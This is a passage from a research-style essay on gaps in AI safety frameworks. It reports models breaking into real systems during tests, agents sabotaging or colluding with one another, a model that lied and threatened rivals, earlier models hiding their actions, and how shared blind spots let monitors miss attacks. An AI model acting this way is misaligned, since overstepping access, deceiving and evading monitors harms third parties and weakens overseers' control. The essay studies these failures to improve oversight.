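A new version would also have to settle whether to put the danger of testing under cybersecurity or give it separate rules. Putting it under cybersecurity would be simpler, but rules written for cybersecurity tests might not cover other tests. For example, an agent with access to an automated laboratory could go beyond its task during a test of biological skills. Rules for any test that gives a capable model tools and removes its safeguards would cover both kinds of test.

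### Similar incidents at other developers

The break-in led Anthropic to look through its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the models reached the internet because another company had misconfigured the test environment. According to Axios, Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems before release.

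Anthropic had not noticed the three break-ins at the time. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, so a break-in occurred in about one run in 47,000. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of finding one. But someone who checked whether the models could reach the internet would have found the fault in the first run. It is often easier to check for the conditions that make a harm possible than for the harm itself, but a tester will check for those conditions only if the threat model includes the way they lead to the harm.

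On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Unlike in Anthropic's three cases, the missing safeguard was not better isolation, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### A higher rating from the same argument

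Anthropic had seen signs of this behaviour and included it in its risk analysis three months before the incidents, but gave it little weight. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for previous models. In a revised version, Anthropic reported that it had observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of the model had in rare cases actively hidden what they were doing. It did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

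In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. Anthropic said that its arguments would probably still support "very low", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

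Ord and colleagues recommend roughly this correction, increasing a calculated risk to allow for the chance that the calculation is wrong. The incidents could make Anthropic's whole argument less trustworthy without refuting any particular step. A company that raised its rating only after finding the faulty step would react too late to mechanisms it does not yet understand.

The change gives little guidance on what to do differently, however, because it altered a number and left the account of how harm could happen much the same. For each of several types of risk from misaligned behaviour, the report multiplies the probability that the behaviour occurs, the harm it would do, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It then considers eight paths to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, or copying itself out of the company's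 control, and argues that other paths add little risk.

Mowshowitz disputes that last step. He argues that a company that lists eight dangers and explains how it has handled each has shown that it can deal with dangers it anticipated, which is weak evidence that it can deal with ones it didn't. He also points out that the threat model focuses on harm that a model intends, but much of the harm at OpenAI was incidental. The agents were trying to pass a test and damaged other people's systems and OpenAI's own training process along the way.

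The size of the harm depends on what the agent can reach. Anthropic could reply that its report is about catastrophes, and that an agent that breaks into a few servers to pass a test is far from causing one. But an agent that alters a training dataset to make its own task easier could affect every model trained on that data, without planning to. Including that path would give Anthropic a reason to check its data for accidental changes as well as deliberate sabotage. The path therefore belongs in the threat model, by the test of whether including it would change a decision.

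Anthropic also reasons that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring has an independent 20 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it has a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20. But if all 20 happen somewhere that nobody monitors, the chance is zero. Mowshowitz uses the 141,006 unnoticed cases of internet access to make this objection. Those cases happened in tests, not in Anthropic's everyday work, so they don't refute the argument, but they do show that more attempts don't make detection more likely when the same gap in monitoring hides them all.

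Both Mowshowitz and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) note that offensive hacking is not among the report's main threat models. Mowshowitz understands the reasoning that hacking may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with it in practice. The blog post also describes a gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests about chemistry and biology, which went unnoticed for eleven months. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it changed its earlier assessment of that risk for the worse.

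At the end of August, Anthropic was still analysing its own incidents and the institute's in depth. Kahn (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had also paused some of its training.

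## Do the frameworks miss what many AI systems do together?

Developers mostly test one model at a time, so they can miss harm that arises when models interact, just as checking the shadow banks one by one would have missed the risk of a run on all of them.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent doing this on a quiet system might well have got its job done and passed a test.

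Copies of the same model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choices. In another of the company's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a coding project the same name. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a case in which nine agents with identical prompts learned that one of two services was working again. All nine chose it, leaving the other idle, and they completed fewer jobs than they could have expected if each had chosen at random with the right odds. Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more because they will have different instructions and histories and will not all run on the same model.

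### Failed coordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides failures between AI systems into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, their goals differ, and the outcome could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In collusion, they cooperate when people don't want them to.

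To illustrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed the rule it had learned, so testing them separately would have found nothing wrong. The researchers chose incompatible rules on purpose, so the result shows such failures can happen but not how common they are.

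In one example of conflict from Anthropic, the company told three agents to convert the same program, each to a different programming language, but didn't tell them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' work.

The example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's AI agents, but agents can collude too. In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Sellers without one used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny, so cutting off private messages did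 not restore competition.

Hammond and colleagues point out that collusion could also defeat safety measures in which one AI system checks another. The checkers can also fail together without colluding.

### Reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose that three AI reviewers check a program for dangerous faults, and each misses 10 per cent of them. If they err independently, all three miss a fault 0.1 per cent of the time:

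0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share. All three then miss the 5 per cent of faults that fall in the blind spot. Each misses about 5.3 per cent of the remaining faults, independently of the others. The chance that all three miss a fault is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 0.0501

or about 5 per cent, 50 times as high as before. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would leave it at 5 per cent. A developer who tested each reviewer separately would measure a 10 per cent miss rate in both cases, and could tell them apart only by comparing which faults each reviewer missed.

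Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent for random guesses. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

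That figure does not measure how often models are wrong on the same question, which is what matters for the reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from it, and the study compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

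Researchers summarise such overlap by the correlation between errors, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the models always err together. A panel of n models then carries about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on picking the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The reviewers with the shared blind spot have a correlation of 0.47, which is between the two measured values.

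Neither study tested models on spotting dangerous behaviour, so the 5 per cent is not an estimate for any real monitoring system. Some of Kohli's sentences are also ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people about them is not always wrong. But the studies cast doubt on the obvious remedy of using models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company did. Adding five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the three leading models were slightly more accurate by majority vote than this mixed panel, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to get more independence.

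### When nobody checks the whole

Agents can also fail together by dividing up the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

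The researchers made it impossible to stay within the budget and also catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that treated n patients spent an average of 500 + 35n dollars per patient. It could treat at most 14 within the budget, which meant missing at least half the cases. To catch 95 per cent, it had to treat at least 27, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient.

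In each team, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases that the teams' programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the share a single agent's programs caught. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behavior by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

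A program that treated fewer patients scored lower on safety but also cost less, so someone who cared mainly about the budget might have preferred the teams' programs. Still, a developer who had tested only the single agent would have expected a much more cautious program than the team delivered.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This is a statistical association, so another cause could have affected both the behaviours and the score. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently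 explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The attempted fixes are stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which teams got them. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average score by 32 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some teams but not others. The study covers only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

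### When agents serve different people

The agents in those teams at least shared a task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user and had the users compete for a shared resource. They tested five models in 77 scenarios, each involving a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, or a queue for software changes. In each scenario, they compared a team of agents with a single coordinator that served all the users.

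In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers wanted more than the budget allowed, so some jobs had to wait. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 30 per cent for teams whose agents could message one another and 7 per cent for teams whose agents could not. The coordinator did better partly because it received every user's request directly. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

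Even when agents could communicate, they often did not see messages in time. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as paying more than an even share. The agent that completed the order had been sent the request in at least 94 per cent of cases, but had it in view when it did so in only 47 to 67 per cent. The researchers then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the check.

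A good result for the group can also hide harm to one of its members. In the computing scenarios, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a developer who looked only at the total score would have counted the interference as an improvement.

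Separate agents don't necessarily do worse. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. But the fixes that worked varied by setting, and some required a lead with authority over everyone's agents. Agents that belong to different companies will often have no such lead.

### What current frameworks say about groups

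None of the tracked or research categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is specifically about how agents affect one another. Autonomous replication comes closest, because a model that copies itself creates a group, but the category does not cover how the copies would interact. OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, two months after Hammond and colleagues described the risks of such interactions, so the omission looks like neglect rather than a failure to discover them.

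The EU code does not name groups of agents as a separate risk either, but a company could treat a failure involving many agents as loss of control or assess it under the code's wider duty.

Some governments' guidance on using agents covers groups of agents more fully. A companion report to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes "Multi-Agent Stability" one of ten principles for managing risks from agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), sets out a framework for agents that work across several organisations.

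Developers' tests have the same gap as their frameworks. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) found only two exceptions in companies' system cards: some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents compete in business. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which exists to promote this type of research and also published the report by Hammond and colleagues, but anyone can check the claim against the system cards.

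### Do existing categories already cover the risk?

A developer could reply that frameworks already track cybersecurity, and that this category includes cyberattacks by a thousand agents. An Anthropic experiment gives this reply some support. It compared 45 agents looking for software flaws together with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods found roughly as many flaws for the same amount of computing. A test of one agent may therefore be a fair guide to how well a group can find flaws, though Anthropic expects groups that specialise and coordinate to outperform agents working alone in future.

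The problem may also shrink as models improve. When Anthropic gave agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to use, 98 per cent of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or not at all. Developers are also training agents to work together. OpenAI lets models delegate work to other agents in some of its training, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) expected such training to replace teams that rely on clever prompts.

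Better models and more training are unlikely to be enough, though. Mythos Preview was the most capable model in the sepsis study and had the largest gap. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems become more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. Training can also replace one failure with another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from other agents made them more likely to defer to one another, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic had the opposite problem when it trained a model to resist hostile agents and do well in business. The model lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, and this behaviour stopped when Anthropic left out that training.

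The existing categories cover many of the outcomes but not the paths to them, and this omission matters because including those paths would change decisions. A hospital supplier that knew about the sepsis result would test the whole team and appoint a safety lead, and a developer that relied on three AI reviewers would measure how often all three miss the same fault. However, the frameworks may not need a new category, because developers could run the tests in each existing category on groups as well as on single agents.

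It is less clear that the omission could lead to a catastrophe. The experiments produced wasted budgets, spoiled orders and harm to simulated patients, which fall far short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anderson argues that the danger could be larger because many copies of a model may work in the same environment, such as a developer's codebase, where something could make them all misbehave at once. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) already includes sabotage as a threat model, and the company's August report discusses misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Anderson considers the August report thoughtful but thinks it underestimates failures that spread widely across copies.

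Such failures would weaken Anthropic's argument that monitoring would catch at least one of many attempts. When a model makes attempts one after another, the company can stop the rest once it catches one. But if 20 copies each make one attempt at once, and monitoring has a 20 per cent chance of catching each, on average 16 will go unnoticed.

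## Do the frameworks miss harm that builds up through the economy and institutions?

In most experiments with groups of agents, something went visibly wrong with a task. Harm can also build up while every AI system does what its owner asks, because many separate decisions to use AI can change how an economy or a government works. Researchers have described several ways this could happen: institutions that need people less may serve them less, a small group may use AI to take power, and lost wages or automated trading may cause an economic crisis.

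### Institutions that need people less

Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people underestimate how much this dependence protects them, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

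AI could remove the dependence step by step, without any AI system having to seek power or disobey anyone. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so can sell more cheaply. Wages shrink as a share of income, so the state collects less of its revenue from workers and more from AI profits. It then loses little by neglecting the schools and health of people who no longer fund it. AI also takes over policing and administration, which leaves fewer officials who could refuse an order and makes protests easier to suppress.

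The closest historical evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and depend less on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that a government can become more independent of its citizens when it doesn't need their taxes. This supports one link in the chain, but the pattern isn't a firm rule, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rentier states also still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so they can't show what would happen if that need disappeared too.

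One remedy would be to tax AI profits and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. The remedy would work only as long as the government kept acting in their interest.

A process like this is easy to miss because it has no decisive moment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and mass unemployment make one another worse. The scenario shows how such harms could combine, but not how likely they are to do so. Gradual disempowerment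 would not need a final shock, because people could permanently lose their influence while the economy kept growing.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment on a smaller scale, in people's real use of language models. It suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A team that works faster could win the business even if its output reflects human values less well. The study describes the disempowerment in Kulveit's scenario as more permanent and structural, so data on individual conversations can reveal at most an early part of it.

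### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that wages may disappear but disputes that everyone would then lose power. Some people would still own companies and shares, and would receive the income that AI produced. The few who run the leading states and AI companies would also want to stay in charge, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing control. If most people lost their influence, the result would be an extreme concentration of power. The notes' guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either such a concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

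This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it leaves much of the mechanism unrefuted. The two outcomes may look much the same to someone who lives on wages and owns no shares.

The notes also argue that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, but that time helps only if they keep the means to respond. Voters who still have influence can make a government share out AI profits, but they may not be able to if they wait until the state no longer needs them.

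In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People who lose work often organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters fought for limits on AI in 2023. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws. If Jedlička is right, the threat model of gradual disempowerment omits mechanisms that could slow disempowerment.

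The objection is only partly fair, because both accounts mention resistance. Kulveit and colleagues think AI-equipped security forces might predict and shut down unrest before it put any pressure on the government, and that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and the public. Kasirzadeh suggests that resistance could provoke more surveillance. These arguments show how resistance might fail, but not that it usually would. Jedlička does not assume that resistance would end well either, since it could lead to serious social conflict.

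OpenAI's five tests would probably keep gradual disempowerment off its list of tracked risks. The risk has a plausible pathway, and would be irremediable if Kulveit and colleagues are right. But a developer can't measure it by testing a model, because no model's capabilities determine how much a state depends on its citizens. It may not count as severe either, since OpenAI defines severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. California's law leaves out gradual disempowerment because no single incident causes it.

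### Taking power with fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe a much faster route to concentrated power. They note in the summary that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. If enough of them refuse to cooperate, a coup fails.

AI that surpassed the best human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons development could weaken this check in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leaders of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, and the army might then adopt those systems without knowing about that loyalty. Or a few senior people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to gain influence until they could seize control.

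The evidence for this is indirect. Coups have always needed human support, and nobody has yet staged one with AI replacing that support. The full mechanism requires an army that relies heavily on AI. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that hundreds of agents can carry out an attack that no person ordered, but they attacked computer systems, which is very different from holding a capital city.

Competition is a reason to doubt that one group could keep a decisive advantage. Danielsson (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on financial stability, that models anyone can download are months rather than years behind the best ones. But a coup might take less time than that, and its opponents would also need enough computing power to run their models on a similar scale.

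A coup could fail OpenAI's tests because it might kill few people, and because the danger depends on who controls a model as well as on what the model can do. Companies also have a conflict of interest in setting rules about coups. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt one. OpenAI's leaders have the final say under its framework, so the framework gives little protection against them.

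Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Including the mechanism would therefore change decisions, so leaving it out is an error by the test used for other omissions. Outsiders would have to do some of the checks, though, because a leader planning a coup could cancel an internal audit.

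### A slump caused by lost wages

AI could also do economic harm without anybody seeking power. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models what might happen if AI replaced workers faster than the economy created new work for them. A firm replaces some of its staff with AI to save money. Those people spend less, so other firms sell less than they expected and cut their own costs by using more AI. Chen calls this loop the displacement spiral. In simplified form, the model is

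change in labour's share of income = −(direct replacement) − β × (shortfall in demand) + (new work)

where β measures how strongly firms respond to disappointing sales by automating. If new work keeps pace with replacement, labour's share holds up. If it falls somewhat behind, the share declines and then settles. If AI improves fast enough, each round of cuts causes a larger one and the share collapses.

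The spiral matters because workers spend more of their income than owners of capital do. Chen assumes that workers spend 85 per cent of it and owners 15 per cent. Labour's share of income was 56 per cent in 2024, so consumption would be

0.85 × 56 + 0.15 × 44 = 54.2 per cent of output

If labour's share fell to 46 per cent, consumption would fall by 7 points to 47.2 per cent of output. Chen acknowledges that the assumption about owners' spending is deliberately harsh, since other studies find that they spend 30 to 40 per cent. If they spent 35 per cent, consumption would fall by 5 points.

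The damage could spread to lenders, because the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be well paid and the best-paid fifth of Americans do roughly half or more of the country's spending. In one of Chen's examples, a borrower who earns 1.5 times their debt payments has about a 2 per cent chance of default. A permanent 20 per cent loss of income raises that chance to 18 per cent, and a 30 per cent loss raises it to 40 per cent. A bank would have been right to judge the loan safe before the borrower lost income. This would become a mortgage crisis only if many borrowers lost income together and could not renegotiate their loans.

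Chen simulated three speeds of AI progress without a government response. At 5 per cent a year, labour's share of income declined slowly. At 20 per cent, consumption fell by 5 to 12 per cent over ten years, compared with 5 per cent in the American recession of 2007 to 2009. At 40 per cent, consumption fell by 15 to 30 per cent. Adding prompt and large payments to households prevented the worst outcomes. In a further 2,000 simulations with varied assumptions, the median result was benign, but about 14 per cent produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30 per cent. That 14 per cent depends on the ranges chosen for the assumptions, so it isn't the probability of a crisis.

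The most dramatic result does not fit the model's own numbers. Labour's share is supposed to collapse once AI progress passes a threshold. With β at 0.30, workers spending 85 per cent of their income, and a value of 0.15 for how sensitive replacement is to AI progress, the threshold without any new work is

(1 − 0.30 × 0.85) / (0.30 × 0.85) × 0.15 = 0.44

or 44 per cent a year, and new work raises it further. Even the fastest scenario, at 40 per cent, stays below it, although Chen presents that scenario as an example of collapse. The spiral also needs firms to keep misjudging demand, because the model measures the shortfall against the sales they expected. If they saw the fall coming, this part of the loop would stop.

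### What the data show so far

Chen compared 22 groups of occupations and found that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the groups more exposed to AI. But most of this gap already existed between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT, and the rest was small enough to be due to chance. Exposure had no clear relationship with employment.

National figures are also inconclusive. Labour's share of income has dropped by about 19 per cent from its 1960 peak, which is consistent with the mechanism, but Chen attributes the fall to globalisation, earlier automation and the rise of dominant firms. Evidence on productivity is mixed. In controlled experiments, AI sped up individual tasks by 14 to 56 per cent. But in a field study, experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, a result that may not hold for newer tools.

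Strong economic growth would be weak evidence against the spiral, because output can rise while wages stagnate, a gap that Chen calls "Ghost GDP". Consumer spending is a better guide because falling spending drives the spiral. A hiring freeze would be harder to see than layoffs because the lost jobs are never created. Chen would consider the scenario largely disproved if, by 2028, wages in exposed occupations had kept up with the average, new work had appeared as fast as in earlier waves of automation, falling prices had raised the typical household's real income, and defaults had not risen in exposed sectors.

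An economic slump this large would easily meet OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. But it would fail the measurability test, because the harm depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, what new jobs appear and whether governments support incomes.

### Markets that people cannot read

Brunnermeier (2026) examined a danger within financial markets in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole conference, where Rajan gave his warning in 2005. Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one side knows something the other doesn't. The seller of a faulty car knows about a fault that the buyer doesn't, but the buyer at least understands what a fault is. Under what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding, one side can predict how the other will respond, while the other consistently misreads the first.

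In a 2016 game of Go, for example, the AI system AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators took for a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win.

Suppose AI traders start selling bonds. Human traders can't tell whether the sellers have found a real problem, so they hesitate to buy and the price falls further. The AI traders have learned from the central bank's speeches and past decisions when it tends to rescue a market. They can take risks that leave the bank little choice but to step in, and it may recognise the trap only afterwards. The bank's openness, which normally helps markets work, makes it easier to exploit.

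Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative, extreme scenario and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks. The scenario also requires that people remain unable to understand the AI's strategies. Commentators eventually understood AlphaGo's move, which ended the asymmetry. Central banks might also come to understand a trading strategy, but they would have to do so before it did the damage.

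### When similar systems all sell

Danielsson is more concerned about AI systems that resemble one another. Banks usually try to make profits, but when a rare crisis threatens, they care most about survival. They can then hold on to their assets, which calms the market, or sell before everyone else does to get the best price. When the investment fund Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted quickly and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion.

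A simplified example shows why it matters whether funds use similar models. Suppose ten funds hold the same asset, each fund that sells lowers its price by one point, and bad news has already lowered it by three. If the first fund sells after a total fall of 2 points, the second after 4, and so on up to 20, two funds sell and the price falls by five points in total. If all ten use the same model and sell after a fall of three, the total is 13. If the shared model's threshold is five, none sell. Identical models can therefore make a market calmer until a shock is large enough to make all the funds sell at once.

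Danielsson expects most banks to rely on the same few models and data suppliers, and thinks AI could shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. An AI system that predicts official help will arrive too late has more reason to sell immediately. Similar episodes occurred before modern AI. In August 2007, for example, funds with the same strategies lost money when they sold together.

It is less certain that today's AI traders would behave alike. In an experiment that Brunnermeier cites, simple learning algorithms coordinated more than language models, which behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Language models share many errors on test questions, but that doesn't show they would sell at the same moment. Supervisors could find out more by running the same simulated shock on the systems that banks actually use.

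A market crash could be severe and immediate, so it comes closer to meeting OpenAI's criteria than the other mechanisms do. But a test of one model would not show how many banks use it or what they hold. OpenAI could also argue that the risk is not net new, because automated trading contributed to crashes long before 2021.

### Could a crash weaken safety work?

A fall in the value of AI companies could hurt the wider economy if it left lenders with large losses. Danielsson thinks the main danger is obscure AI debt held by banks, because bank losses would reduce lending and disrupt payments. Losses to shareholders would mostly stay with them.

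A crash might also affect safety at the developers themselves, though this is conjecture. Suppose a developer spends 100 on computing for its AI agents and another 20 on monitoring them, roughly the ratio OpenAI reports. If it has to save 10, it could halve the monitoring or cut both budgets by about 8 per cent. Halving the monitoring protects the work that brings in money, and customers might never notice.

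A shortage of money could also have the opposite effect. A developer that can afford fewer large training runs might build dangerous capabilities more slowly, giving safety researchers more time. To learn which effect is stronger, researchers could compare how much developers spent on monitoring and testing, relative to other computing, before and after funding became scarce.

### Who should model these risks?

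No developer can manage gradual disempowerment alone. A developer that refused to sell to companies that were cutting jobs would mostly lose those customers to a competitor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that much of the work must happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. Governments control the taxes and benefits this would require. They could also collect data for some of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of output and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

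Central banks are better placed to model the financial risks because they can see many banks at once. Brunnermeier wants their stress tests to include a case in which a widely used AI model fails, is compromised or suddenly withdrawn. Supervisors would check whether banks could switch to a rival or an older model and keep essential services running. But Danielsson warns that supervisors may use the same AI models as the banks. They would then miss the same risks and could mistake their agreement with the banks for evidence that nothing is wrong.

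Governments are a less reliable safeguard against coups because heads of state and military officials might attempt one. Legislatures, courts and outside auditors would need enough access to check both the companies and the government.

Developers would still have to supply information that nobody else has, such as how many banks depend on a particular model. Developers' own safety decisions could also cause the shock that Brunnermeier describes. If a developer found a dangerous flaw and withdrew a model overnight, banks that relied on it might be unable to manage their cash the next morning. A framework that provides for emergency withdrawal should therefore also specify whom the developer will warn and what the model's users can switch to.

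## How can a missing mechanism be found and added?

Developers could fill some of the gaps in their threat models by searching the literature. Researchers had already published work on groups of agents and on gradual disempowerment, for example. Other mechanisms depend on how a particular company operates, such as who can stop a test and what they know when they decide, so a developer has to study its own operations to find them.

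### Looking for unsafe interactions

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking which part could break and what would follow. This works poorly for accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use on aircraft, cars and railways, covers those accidents too. Mylius (2025) applies it to frontier AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*.

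The method has four steps, which the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in can illustrate. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or conditions that could lead to those losses. One loss would be damage to another company's computers, and one hazard would be an agent under test that can reach the internet. Reversing the hazard gives the rule that agents under test must not reach the internet.

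Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, including people and teams as well as software. It shows instructions going one way and feedback coming back. At OpenAI, on-call staff could stop a test, and the feedback they received included security alerts.

The analysts then take each instruction and ask four questions about it. For the instruction to stop a test, the answers might look like this:

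| Could it be dangerous to... | Example |
|---|---|
| not give the instruction? | On 27 June, staff let the test continue after an alert |
| give it? | Stopping the test could erase the records of what the agents did |
| give it at the wrong time? | Staff could stop the test after the agents have already copied passwords |
| apply it for the wrong length of time? | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new message board the next day |

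Finally, the analysts ask why someone might act in each of these ways, because each cause needs a different fix. Staff might let a test continue because they expect a hacking test to look like hacking, because nobody has told them about the message board, or because they have to justify stopping a test but not continuing it.

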